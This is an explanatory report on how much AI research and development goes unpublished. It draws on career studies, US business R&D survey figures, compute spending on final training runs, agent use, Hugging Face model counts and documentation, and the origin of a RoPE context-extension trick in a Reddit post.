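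Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. They set the weights so that the two groups matched on average in age, education, job history, publication record and the most common referee score on their papers. Before weighting, that score averaged 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected authors. Afterwards, both averaged 6.3. The match was much closer than before but not perfect, since the accepted papers' mean score was still 0.38 points higher.

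Among authors who weren't already at a top firm, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at one by 2.9 percentage points a year later and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD). So the six firms recruit people because they publish, or at least because publishing gets them noticed.

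The ICLR comparison measures only where people go, so it can't show how many papers are missing. To estimate that, Miserocchi and colleagues used their larger dataset to compare people who joined one of the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs, from five years before the move to five years after. By the fifth year after the move, those at the firms were publishing 57% fewer papers than expected from their earlier record and the other group's trend. The gap was 46% for AI papers and about 65% for papers in other areas of computer science.

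From these gaps, they roughly estimated that if the people who chose the six firms had taken academic jobs instead, the public would have had about 1,050 more AI papers a year and 1,978 more in the rest of computer science. For comparison, five of the largest AI conferences published a total of 6,616 papers in 2021, although the missing AI papers would have been spread over 24 conferences.

This 57% is close to Akcigit and colleagues' 65%, which is encouraging because the two teams used different data and comparison groups. The total of roughly 3,000 papers is much less certain. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that researchers may publish more than usual before they move, to impress the firms. If so, some of the later fall would have happened anyway, and the estimate is too high. But the people who joined the firms had also been increasing their AI output faster than the others, so the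 estimate is too low if they would have kept that up at a university.

Two other problems make the loss look too large. First, the calculation treats everyone who joined a top firm as if they would otherwise have taken a tenure-track job, but there are far too few of those jobs. Without Google's offer, many would have gone to a different company. Second, professors put their names on their students' papers, so a new professor's count includes work that the students might have done under somebody else.

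On the other hand, the estimate covers only six firms. It excludes OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese laboratories and the thousands of ordinary companies that hire computer scientists.

Finally, Miserocchi and colleagues counted only conference papers. A preprint that a Google researcher never submitted to one of the 89 conferences is missing from their data, even though anyone can read it. Some of the 3,000 missing papers may therefore exist as preprints. The 3,000 figure is best read as a rough measure of how much conference publishing the six firms' hiring displaces, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

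### Are companies leaving the conferences?

Conference publication records cover later years than the career data and suggest that industry's presence has shrunk. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to read each paper and record whether any author worked in industry. They checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model was right about this roughly 96% of the time.

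The share of papers with an industry author rose in the early years, peaked between 2018 and 2021, and then fell noticeably. Coakley and colleagues describe this as fewer industry papers, but their chart shows a percentage, and the conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. If industry's share had hypothetically dropped from 30% to 20% in that time, the number of industry papers would still have risen from about 1,985 to about 2,405. The number would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than 45% of its 2021 value.

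Funding records show a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to identify who funded the research. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The number of company-funded papers may again have hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. Coakley and colleagues' five conferences published 18% more papers in 2022 than in 2020, and if these ten grew as fast, the number of company-funded papers fell by only about 3%.

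Acknowledgements also leave out a lot. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and a company's own employees may have no grant to mention, so their papers could be counted as "unfunded". Gnewuch and Ruas therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so they had to substitute another conference.

A company can stop publishing at conferences but still publish elsewhere. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies are moving to faster and cheaper outlets, citing Meta's LLaMA report, which came out only as a preprint. A fall in conference papers can mean that companies changed where they publish, that they disclosed less in each publication, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 report, or that they stopped writing papers. Neither study provides a way to distinguish these explanations.

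The two studies support the more modest claim that industry's published output has not kept up with its work, unless companies moved most of their papers elsewhere. Industry's share of conference papers stopped growing around 2020, while its spending and hiring were rising quickly.

### The papers that companies still publish

The company-funded papers that do get published are cited more than other papers. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. They classed 12% of company-funded papers as having a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups. The share of company-funded papers was falling by 2022, but other AI researchers were citing them more.

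Miserocchi and colleagues found something similar when they followed individuals. After joining one of the six firms, people became less likely to publish anything that other researchers cited. But relative to the new academics, they became more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. They became less likely to write such a highly cited paper in other areas of computer science. The firms seem to reduce the number of papers their researchers write, but not the number of important AI papers, which they may even increase.

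This is the best evidence against the idea that companies have simply stopped publishing, and it means that counting missing papers exaggerates the loss to science. If a researcher who wrote two minor papers and one good one each year now writes only the good one, output falls by two-thirds, but readers lose much less than that.

Still, a paper can draw many citations because researchers use the software it describes. Gnewuch and Ruas mention one such paper, on PyTorch, the free machine-learning software that Meta created. A company can publish a famous paper about its free tools while saying nothing about how it filters its training data. Citation counts indicate how useful published work is to other researchers, but not how useful the unpublished work would have been.

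The quality of industry's papers may also have improved because companies have become more selective about what they publish. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers included seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as the code, the data and the hardware used. From 2018 onwards, industry papers more often scored higher than academic ones. The researchers suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, published when the material no longer gives the company an edge. But the difference between the groups over the whole decade could have been due to chance, and in recent years academics were still more likely to share their code at nearly every conference.

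If that explanation is right, industry's papers are a poor sample of its work. They over-represent projects that a company could disclose without much harm to its business, and reading more of them would not correct the bias.

Estimates of how much industry publishes differ partly because they define an industry paper differently. Miserocchi and colleagues say that more than 45% of AI conference papers involve at least one industry researcher. In Akcigit and colleagues' American data, industry's share of AI papers is 32%. Gnewuch and Ruas find that companies funded about 10% of the conference papers from 2018 to 2022, and the unicorns led only 0.1% of AI papers in 2025. These numbers don't contradict each other, because a paper by four professors and a Google intern would count toward the 45% but probably not the 10%, and could not count toward the 0.1%.

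### Missing papers and missing work

It is tempting to treat missing papers as a measure of hidden work. A simple example shows why they aren't the same.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each wrote two papers a year at a university, and write 65% fewer after moving to companies. Their combined output would fall by 1,300 papers a year, from 2,000 to 700. That number of moves is realistic, since Akcigit and colleagues' data contain about 12,000 academic AI researchers around 2020, of whom 3.4% a year were leaving for industry. At that rate, 1,000 would leave in roughly two and a half years.

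Even as a count of papers, 1,300 may be too high, because researchers often write together and the sum counts a shared paper once for each of them. If every paper had two of these 1,000 people as authors, only 650 papers would be missing.

The missing papers and the companies' unpublished work are mostly about different things. A computer-vision researcher might leave a university project on recognising birds to make a phone company's cameras work in poor light. The missing papers are the ones about birds, and their results don't exist because the researcher stopped the project. The unpublished work is whatever the researcher has discovered about cameras, and the estimate of missing papers contains no information about that.

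The amount of unpublished work could therefore be almost anything. With a company's computers and data, the 1,000 researchers might run enough experiments to fill 5,000 papers a year, or half of them might become managers and do no research. The estimate is 1,300 in both cases. The researchers will also disclose some of what they learn through patents, code and posts on the company's blog. If they patent at the rate Akcigit and colleagues found, they will obtain about 320 more patents a year than before.

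Suppose the companies also employ 4,000 engineers who have never written a paper. They prepare the data, fix the training runs and improve the same products as the researchers, and hardly any of this work is published. The estimate stays at 1,300, because the engineers had no papers to give up. Both career studies find people through their publications, so they miss the unpublished work of anyone who has never written a paper.

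## How large is the industrial work behind the papers?

Companies pay engineers and rent computers whether or not anyone writes a paper, so spending figures cover people and projects that publication records miss. The figures also include work that does get published, and they don't show what anyone learned. We can therefore use them to estimate roughly how large industrial AI work is as a whole, but we can only guess how much of it is unpublished.

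### What American companies spend

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, and the Census Bureau survey American companies every year about their research and development (R&D), including how much of it concerned AI. The survey goes to about 46,000 companies, chosen to represent more than a million. NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from the 2022 survey, puts AI R&D at $37.0 billion across about 3,960 companies. NCSES reported $20.6 billion in the same table for 2020 and $28.9 billion for 2021.

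| Year | AI R&D in the US | Companies doing it | Share of all business R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.6 billion | about 3,580 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | $28.9 billion | about 3,790 | 4.8% |
| 2022 | $37.0 billion | about 3,960 | 5.4% |
| 2023 | roughly $65 billion | no figure | 9% |

The last row is calculated differently. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) analysed the survey and found that AI made up 9% of corporate R&D in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026). American businesses spent $722 billion on R&D that year, so AI's share was about $65 billion, or between $61 billion and $69 billion allowing for rounding in the 9% figure.

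That would be a rise of about three-quarters in one year, but some of it may not be real. Companies classify their own spending, and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 they had more reason to call a project AI. NCSES also notes that in 2023 some companies stopped reporting expenses that didn't meet its definition of R&D, and that it won't revise the earlier years to match. If most of those expenses had nothing to do with AI, dropping them would have raised AI's share even if AI spending hadn't grown.

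SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports a total of $765 billion for all business R&D in 2024 but gives no separate figure for AI. If AI's share had stayed at 9%, AI R&D would have been about $69 billion. The share has probably kept rising, so the true figure is likely higher.

More recent data cover only the biggest spenders and don't separate AI from other R&D. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks 60 of the world's largest corporate R&D investors. Their spending grew by 13.9% after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, and by 23% among software and computer services firms, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Samsung grew fastest, and the OECD links the growth to frontier AI. Government R&D budgets in OECD countries fell by 2.7% in 2025, after falling by 3.7% in 2024. Universities depend heavily on that money and publish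 much more readily than companies do, so R&D spending is shifting towards organisations that publish less.

### How far to trust the official figures

NCSES marks its AI totals for 2020, 2021 and 2022 with an "i", which means that more than half of each estimate comes from imputation and reweighting, two ways of adjusting for companies that didn't answer.

Suppose three similar companies receive the survey. The first reports $10 million of AI R&D, the second returns the form but leaves the AI question blank, and the third never replies. The agency fills in the blank with an estimate (imputation), say another $10 million. It then counts the two forms as if they came from three companies (reweighting), which brings the total to $30 million. Companies reported only $10 million of that, so the total would get an "i".

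This works well if the companies that didn't answer resemble those that did. It could fail badly if a large AI developer left the question blank, because few other companies are like it. Answering is compulsory, but NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that only 67% of the companies in the 2022 survey met the standard for a complete response.

In 2022, about 40 companies with at least 25,000 American employees did $17.6 billion of AI R&D, almost half of the total. Their 2020 figure, $7.6 billion, has no "i", so most of it came from companies' actual answers. The 2021 and 2022 figures both have an "i", which makes the growth less certain than the starting point. The upward trend is probably real, but a difference of a few billion dollars between two years doesn't mean much.

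Among companies with at least ten employees that did AI R&D in 2021, those with 250 or more made up 12% of the companies but 89% of the spending, according to NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*. Because spending is so concentrated, a few dozen very large companies deciding to publish less could sharply raise the share of spending that goes to unpublished work, even if thousands of small companies changed nothing.

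The survey leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees. These made up 69% of companies active in AI R&D in 2021, though each probably spent little. The survey collects data on R&D abroad, but its AI totals cover only work done in the United States, so they exclude Google DeepMind's research in London and Chinese companies' work in China.

### What counts as R&D

The survey defines AI broadly, including speech recognition, machine vision, shop recommendations and sales forecasts as well as large models. Companies that make semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for $5.1 billion of the 2022 total. Better chips make AI cheaper to run, but work on chips is very different from training a model.

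The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics defines R&D narrowly. A software project counts only if it involves some uncertainty and adds to scientific or technical knowledge. The definition excludes routine debugging, new features for existing programs, new software built from known methods, and most work that adapts a product to one client. A good deal of applied capability work falls into these categories. For example, an engineer who spends a month connecting a language model to a hospital's records may make the system far more useful without doing any R&D under this definition.

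So using the $37 billion as an estimate of spending on applied capability work introduces errors in both directions, and nobody knows which are bigger.

Most business R&D is development, which means using existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes. In 2023, development accounted for 79% of business R&D spending, compared with 15% for applied research and 6% for basic research. It is the least likely of the three to lead to a paper, since its purpose is a product. Most business R&D workers also aren't in the habit of publishing. Only 7% of the 2.1 million held a PhD.

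These percentages cover all industries, and AI may differ. The categories also overlap at AI companies, where a team that trains a model to solve mathematics problems may be doing applied research and building next year's product at the same time. Some development leads to papers and plenty of research doesn't, so the 79% figure can't be read as the share of AI R&D that goes unpublished.

### AI built by ordinary firms

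The 2022 table is a rare source of figures on companies that don't sell AI. Finance and insurance companies did $894 million of AI R&D, makers of cars and car parts $769 million, medical equipment makers $572 million, food manufacturers $222 million and farm machinery makers $135 million.

Industries other than computers and electronics, information, and professional and technical services together spent about $6.9 billion, a little under a fifth of the total. They include online shopping companies, some of which are effectively technology firms. NCSES withholds the separate amounts for online shopping and for the group that contains ordinary retailers, because the figures could reveal what individual companies spent.

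Figures for individual industries are volatile. Food manufacturers' spending on AI R&D rose from $9 million in 2020 to $222 million in 2022, while pharmaceutical companies' spending fell from $417 million to $218 million. Food manufacturers may have expanded their AI work in those two years, but drug companies certainly didn't abandon theirs. A few firms starting a large project or filling in the form differently could produce changes like these.

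The survey probably misses most of these firms' AI work. A bank that adapts an existing model, or builds a fraud detector from standard methods, usually hasn't done R&D as NCSES defines it. In 2021, 5% of American employers used AI at least a little, but only 1% did any AI R&D. Many of the other 4% probably bought a finished product. But some tuned a model on their own customers' data, and that work doesn't appear in the R&D figures or, most likely, in the literature.

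These figures also predate cheap access to language models, which made it easy for a retailer or an insurer to build its own AI tools. The amount of such work has presumably grown a lot since.

### How much computing goes into the final model

Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three AI developers' spending on R&D computing went on final training runs, the ones that produced released models. They wrote the analysis, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

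| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their totals when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the 2024 research cost at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

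That assumption makes little difference. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. If it hadn't spread the cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

Denain and Wu then listed the models each company released, starting about three months after the spending began, because a company pays for a model's development before the public sees it. The third step was to estimate what each final run cost. For most models they used this formula:

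cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

FLOP are the basic arithmetic operations that training requires, and GPUs are the chips that perform them. Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Training a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, because each chip would perform about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $6.7 million.

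Nobody outside the company knows the real utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. In the example, the most favourable combination gives a cost of $3.6 million and the least favourable $16.9 million. To combine the uncertainties, they drew values at random from the ranges 50,000 times and looked at the spread of the results.

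The cost of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good outputs, is harder to estimate. Chips are less busy during this stage because the model spends much of the time generating answers. The main text of the analysis gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. If the model above also had a reinforcement learning stage a tenth as large, that stage would cost about $1.7 million at 10% utilisation and about $5.6 million at 3%. Estimates for a company whose models relied heavily on reinforcement learning could differ considerably depending on which range is used.

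Epoch AI used another method for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, because it had better evidence about the data centre than about the number of operations. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip per hour, for instance, running 65,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $374 million, most of the $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. The 9.6% therefore depends a lot on guesses about one model.

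MiniMax's share is even more sensitive to a single product. Denain and Wu estimate that its video model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share could be too high, because its total includes only fees paid to outside computing providers. Counting its own hardware would raise the total and lower the share for final runs, unless some of those runs also used that hardware.

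Even with errors of this size, final runs come out as the smaller part at all three companies, whose budgets differ enormously. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Hugging Face's trial runs and debugging for SmolLM3 used a little more than half as much computing as the final run, so by that count the final run took nearly two-thirds of the total. But SmolLM3 was a small model built largely from ideas that others had tested, and the count covers one project rather than a whole company's research.

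Denain and Wu thought that companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and such wide margins, the question remains open.

### Why the other 90% isn't all hidden research

It is tempting to read OpenAI's 9.6% as meaning that some 90% of its research is unpublished. The estimate doesn't support this.

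The remaining money paid for experiments, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), models that OpenAI never released and basic research. Some of that research may have led to papers. Some of the money bought nothing, since chips sit idle between experiments and jobs crash. Denain and Wu therefore warn that their figures measure spending, not calculations. Chips are usually busier during a final run than during experiments, so final runs would make up more than 9.6% of the operations.

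The method behind a final training run may also be unpublished. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.5 without explaining how it trained the model. Both final runs and the rest of the computing include published and unpublished work.

If the three companies in the estimate are typical, most of the computing for a new model goes into finding out how to build it. A paper or technical report about the model usually describes the version that the company released, so readers don't see that earlier work.

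### Private code

Much of this work exists as code that outsiders can't read. GitHub is the most widely used site for storing and sharing code. According to its Octoverse report for 2025, about four-fifths of contributions there went to private projects, even though most projects were public.

The figure covers software of every kind, from banking systems to students' homework, and GitHub's definition of a contribution includes small edits and comments. It could also be too low for the largest companies, some of which keep their main code on their own systems. Still, it shows that private code is normal in software. A company that keeps its AI code private is doing what most companies do with most of their code, and may not have made any decision about secrecy.

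Private code isn't always unpublished work. A team can describe its method fully in a paper without releasing the code, and a private project can become public later.

### Work done by AI agents

Companies now give AI agents a growing part of the work that people used to do. These agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and reading the results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform.

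That number is hard to convert into an amount of research. If 30,000 agents ran day and night for a year, they would work about 263 million hours. If each agent did in an hour what a researcher does in a minute, together they would do as much as about 2,200 people working full time. If each did half an hour's worth, they would do as much as 66,000 people. Both rates are invented, and the count of 30,000 may describe a busy moment. Many agents may also be repeating or checking each other's work, or waiting for a program to finish.

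AI agents make the older measures less useful. They appear in the spending figures as computing costs, not salaries, and aren't counted as R&D workers. The career studies miss them entirely because those studies track people from paper to paper. Headcount also stops being a sensible way to measure the unpublished share if a company's 100 technical staff direct thousands of agents.

AI agents may also widen the gap between the experiments companies run and the ones they publish. A company runs only the promising experiments when each takes an engineer a week, but it can try hundreds of minor variations if an agent can run each one overnight, and no one will want to write up most of them. Agents can draft papers too, but companies have the same competitive reasons to keep a method secret whether a person or an agent discovered it.

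### A rough calculation: dollars per paper

Comparing the spending with the published output gives only a rough answer. The year 2021 is convenient for this because figures exist for both.

- American companies did $28.9 billion of AI R&D.
- Five leading AI conferences published 6,616 papers.
- If 45% of those had at least one author from industry, as Miserocchi and colleagues' figure suggests, that is about 3,000 papers.
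- $28.9 billion ÷ 3,000 papers ≈ $10 million per paper.

The amount of money per paper depends heavily on what counts as an industry paper. Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies funded about 10% of conference papers, which would mean about 660 papers and $44 million for each. Including more conferences, and preprints that never reached one, lowers the figure. With five times as many papers as in the first estimate, it would be about $2 million. The calculation also mismatches the two groups, because it divides American money by papers from all over the world.

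Even if $10 million per paper were exactly right, we couldn't work out how much work is unpublished without knowing what the research in a typical paper cost. If it cost $500,000, the papers would account for 5% of the spending, and if it cost $3 million, they would account for 30%. Companies don't normally publish the cost of individual papers, and it can be hard to divide a project's budget between the work the paper describes and the rest.

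Dollars per paper can rise even when companies aren't hiding more work. If chip prices doubled and companies ran the same experiments and wrote the same papers, each paper would seem to represent much more hidden work. The same would happen if a company hired 1,000 people to adapt its model for customers while its researchers published as before.

The amount of knowledge gained per dollar also varies. A company can spend $10 million making its chatbot work with an old payroll system and learn nothing that anyone else would want to read about.

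## How much open-source AI development happens without papers?

Developers have openly shared millions of AI models and programs online, far more than anyone could describe in papers. Little of this work is secret, but it is hard to find the useful parts and judge whether they work. Forum posts and shared model weights are not peer reviewed and often come with no explanation.

### How many models and projects there are

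Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, held about 2.96 million models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to the technology analyst firm theCUBE Research. That is more than 2,000 new models a day. The number of models added in an average week exceeded the number of papers that five leading AI conferences published in all of 2024.

GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted 4.3 million AI projects on GitHub, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts the number above 5 million by late 2025. The two counts probably use different definitions of an AI project. Many of these projects use AI without developing it. More than 1.1 million public projects contain a software kit for connecting to a language model, and any of them could be a serious tool or a student's first chatbot.

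Activity on GitHub used to give a rough idea of how much work people were doing, but AI agents have made it much less informative. The number of code changes saved by programmers and their agents rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). Agents started 17% of proposed changes in March and more than 40% in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

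### What the counts hide

Suppose a hobbyist trains an existing model on cooking recipes and uploads the result to Hugging Face. Another user then uploads five compressed versions of it, each in two file formats. This compression, called quantisation, stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer. Hugging Face now has 11 more models, but only one involved new training. Counting each conversion as a separate piece of AI development therefore makes the total far too high.

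Many uploads are variations on a few base models. In a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, about one in 20 models on the site. Developers were adding 180 to 210 more every day. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and models prepared for further training. Many of Unsloth's models are themselves versions of Qwen, so some developers are modifying models that had already been modified.

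Even the number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models into family trees that link base models to their descendants. This helps separate new models from variations, although an upload that doesn't name its parent could still look like an original. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows only about 1,500 mainline open models, roughly one for every 2,000 on Hugging Face.

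Some uploads don't work. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) selected 1,600 models from four popular families, excluding small add-on files called adapters, and could run only 1,208. Some of the models that failed were missing weights, and others no longer worked with current software. Three-quarters of the 1,600 were the most downloaded models in their families, so the failure rate among ordinary uploads may well be higher than one in four.

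### Who gets the downloads

Hugging Face reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. By August, according to theCUBE Research, the top 1.5% of models had 99.2% of downloads, and the other 2.9 million or so had 0.8%.

Kahana and colleagues give a more extreme figure: 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads. On a site with two million models, that would be about 30 models, which is hard to reconcile with 200 models getting only half of the downloads. The figure may be a fraction mislabeled as a percentage. A fraction of 0.0015 is 0.15%, or 3,000 models, which would fit the other numbers quite well.

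Figures for how many models are hardly used have a similar problem. Hugging Face said in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while theCUBE Research gives 85.6% for August. New uploads can't explain the difference. Half of January's 2.43 million models is about 1.2 million, and even if all 530,000 models added by August had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would be only about 59%. The two figures must have been calculated differently, or one of them is wrong. Either way, well over a million models have fewer than 200 downloads.

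Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Hugging Face says automated systems inflate download counts for small models, since a testing program may fetch the same model every time it runs. But a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

Still, informal developers seem to have a large effect on which models people run. Unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from about 70% to 37%. Many of these individuals and small groups compress, adapt and redistribute models that companies trained. Their 39% share therefore overstates how much of the underlying work they did, but many people couldn't run the models at all without the compressed versions.

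### How much of it has documentation

A README is an introductory file that explains what a program does and how to use it. In 2025 about 37% of public projects on GitHub didn't have one, according to figures in @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」* (2025). Only 5.5% had a guide for contributors. These figures cover all kinds of software, so the rates for AI projects may differ.

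*Learning From the Best* (2026) took a sample of 66,909 models on Hugging Face and compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples, and more links to GitHub and to arXiv papers. This held for both downloads and likes as measures of popularity. Good documentation may attract users, but developers also have more reason to write it once people are using their model. Either way, someone who looks for models through papers will mostly find the popular ones.

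Even some very popular models have little documentation. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) examined the descriptions of 21 of the most downloaded models and found that three of the descriptions had almost no structure. The paper speculates that these three models spread by word of mouth.

A long description can also leave out what another developer most needs to know. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. They had to recruit four people with a background in computing to collect some details by hand, because neither the site's records nor the models' descriptions supplied enough information.

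### Are good models being overlooked?

The millions of neglected uploads wouldn't matter much if users reliably found the best models. Kahana and colleagues tested whether they do by looking for "hidden gems", little-used models that outperform every popular model in the same family. They searched four families, each descended from one base model: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models in a family are the same size and cost about the same to run, so size doesn't explain a better score.

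From each family they took the 300 most downloaded fine-tuned models and 100 others at random, and did the same with adapters where enough existed. After discarding the ones that wouldn't run, they had just over 2,000 models. Each model answered 2,500 questions on science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. To qualify as a gem, a model had to meet three conditions:

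- it was outside the top 1% of its family by downloads;
- it was in the top 1% by score;
- it scored higher than every model in the top 1% by downloads.

They found a gem in all four families for each of the five subjects and for the combined score. The table gives the results for mathematics and for the combined score.

| Family | Maths: best popular model | Maths: gem | All subjects: best popular model | All subjects: gem |
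|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

The smaller gains could be luck. If the questions were split evenly, each subject had about 500, few enough for chance to easily move a score by two or three points. The best of several hundred models probably also benefited from luck, so its advantage should shrink on new questions. The gain of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B is weak evidence. Luck can't explain a rise from 40.6% to 80.7%, but the test conditions might explain part of it. The researchers cut off maths answers after 512 tokens, so a popular model that wrote long solutions could have lost marks for unfinished answers.

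Of the 24 gems, 19 had no information about performance, and three reported only tests in South-East Asian languages. Users could have found only two by searching the descriptions. One of these was the study's most striking example, the Llama model that scored 96.0% in mathematics. Users had overlooked it even though it came from Nvidia, which had published its results on the same maths test.

The study shows convincingly that downloads are a poor guide to which model is best for a task. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) similarly found only weak correlations between popularity and performance in a set of 500 models. But exceptional models are rare by definition, and Kahana and colleagues describe the vast majority of uploads as low-quality or broken. In every model family and task, most models scored more than 10% below the best one.

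Their search method takes advantage of this to use fewer questions. It gives every model the same 30 questions and immediately drops all but the best 100. In each later round, it gives the remaining models more questions and drops the weakest. With an average of 50 questions per model instead of 2,500, the search typically found a model ranked about third or better. Someone still has to run the tests, though, and 50 questions for each of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives would require about 7.6 million answers. A user who cared about a different task would have to start again.

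### From a Reddit post to a paper on longer texts

Developers informally share methods as well as models, and a few of these methods have had a large influence. One concerns how much text a language model can handle at once.

A transformer needs information about word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Many models, including Meta's LLaMA, get it from rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. When the model compares two tokens, it represents each with a list of d numbers. RoPE splits the list into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow according to the token's position. Pair i turns by this angle for every token:

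θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) radians, for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The base b is usually 10,000. The angles affect the comparison of two tokens only through their difference, so the model can use the distance between them. The first pair turns by one radian per token, which helps to distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the last pair turns thousands of times more slowly and is useful over long distances.

Meta trained the original LLaMA on passages of up to 2,048 tokens. In longer texts, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's predictions become much worse. In June 2023, a developer called kaiokendev and a team at Meta separately proposed dividing every position by a scale factor s. With s = 4, token 8,192 gets the angles that token 2,048 had before. *YaRN* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, describes the two proposals as concurrent, although kaiokendev's was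 a web post and Meta's was a preprint. Dividing the positions also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

Later that month another developer, bloc97, posted a different solution on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. It leaves the positions alone and changes the base, so that the slowest pair turns s times more slowly while the fastest doesn't change. The slowest pair has i = d/2 − 1, so the new base b' must satisfy

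b'^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) ÷ s

which gives

b' = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For s = 4 and d = 128, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016. Since 4^1.016 is about 4.09, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,890. The first pair still turns by one radian per token because any base to the power of zero is 1. A pair in the middle of the list (i = 32) slows by a factor of about two. The last pair slows by exactly four, so at token 8,192 it has turned as far as it used to by token 2,048.

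According to the post, this let LLaMA models handle more than 8,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy and no extra training. Developers could test the claim by changing one number. The makers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, soon added a setting for the method and credited the Reddit post.

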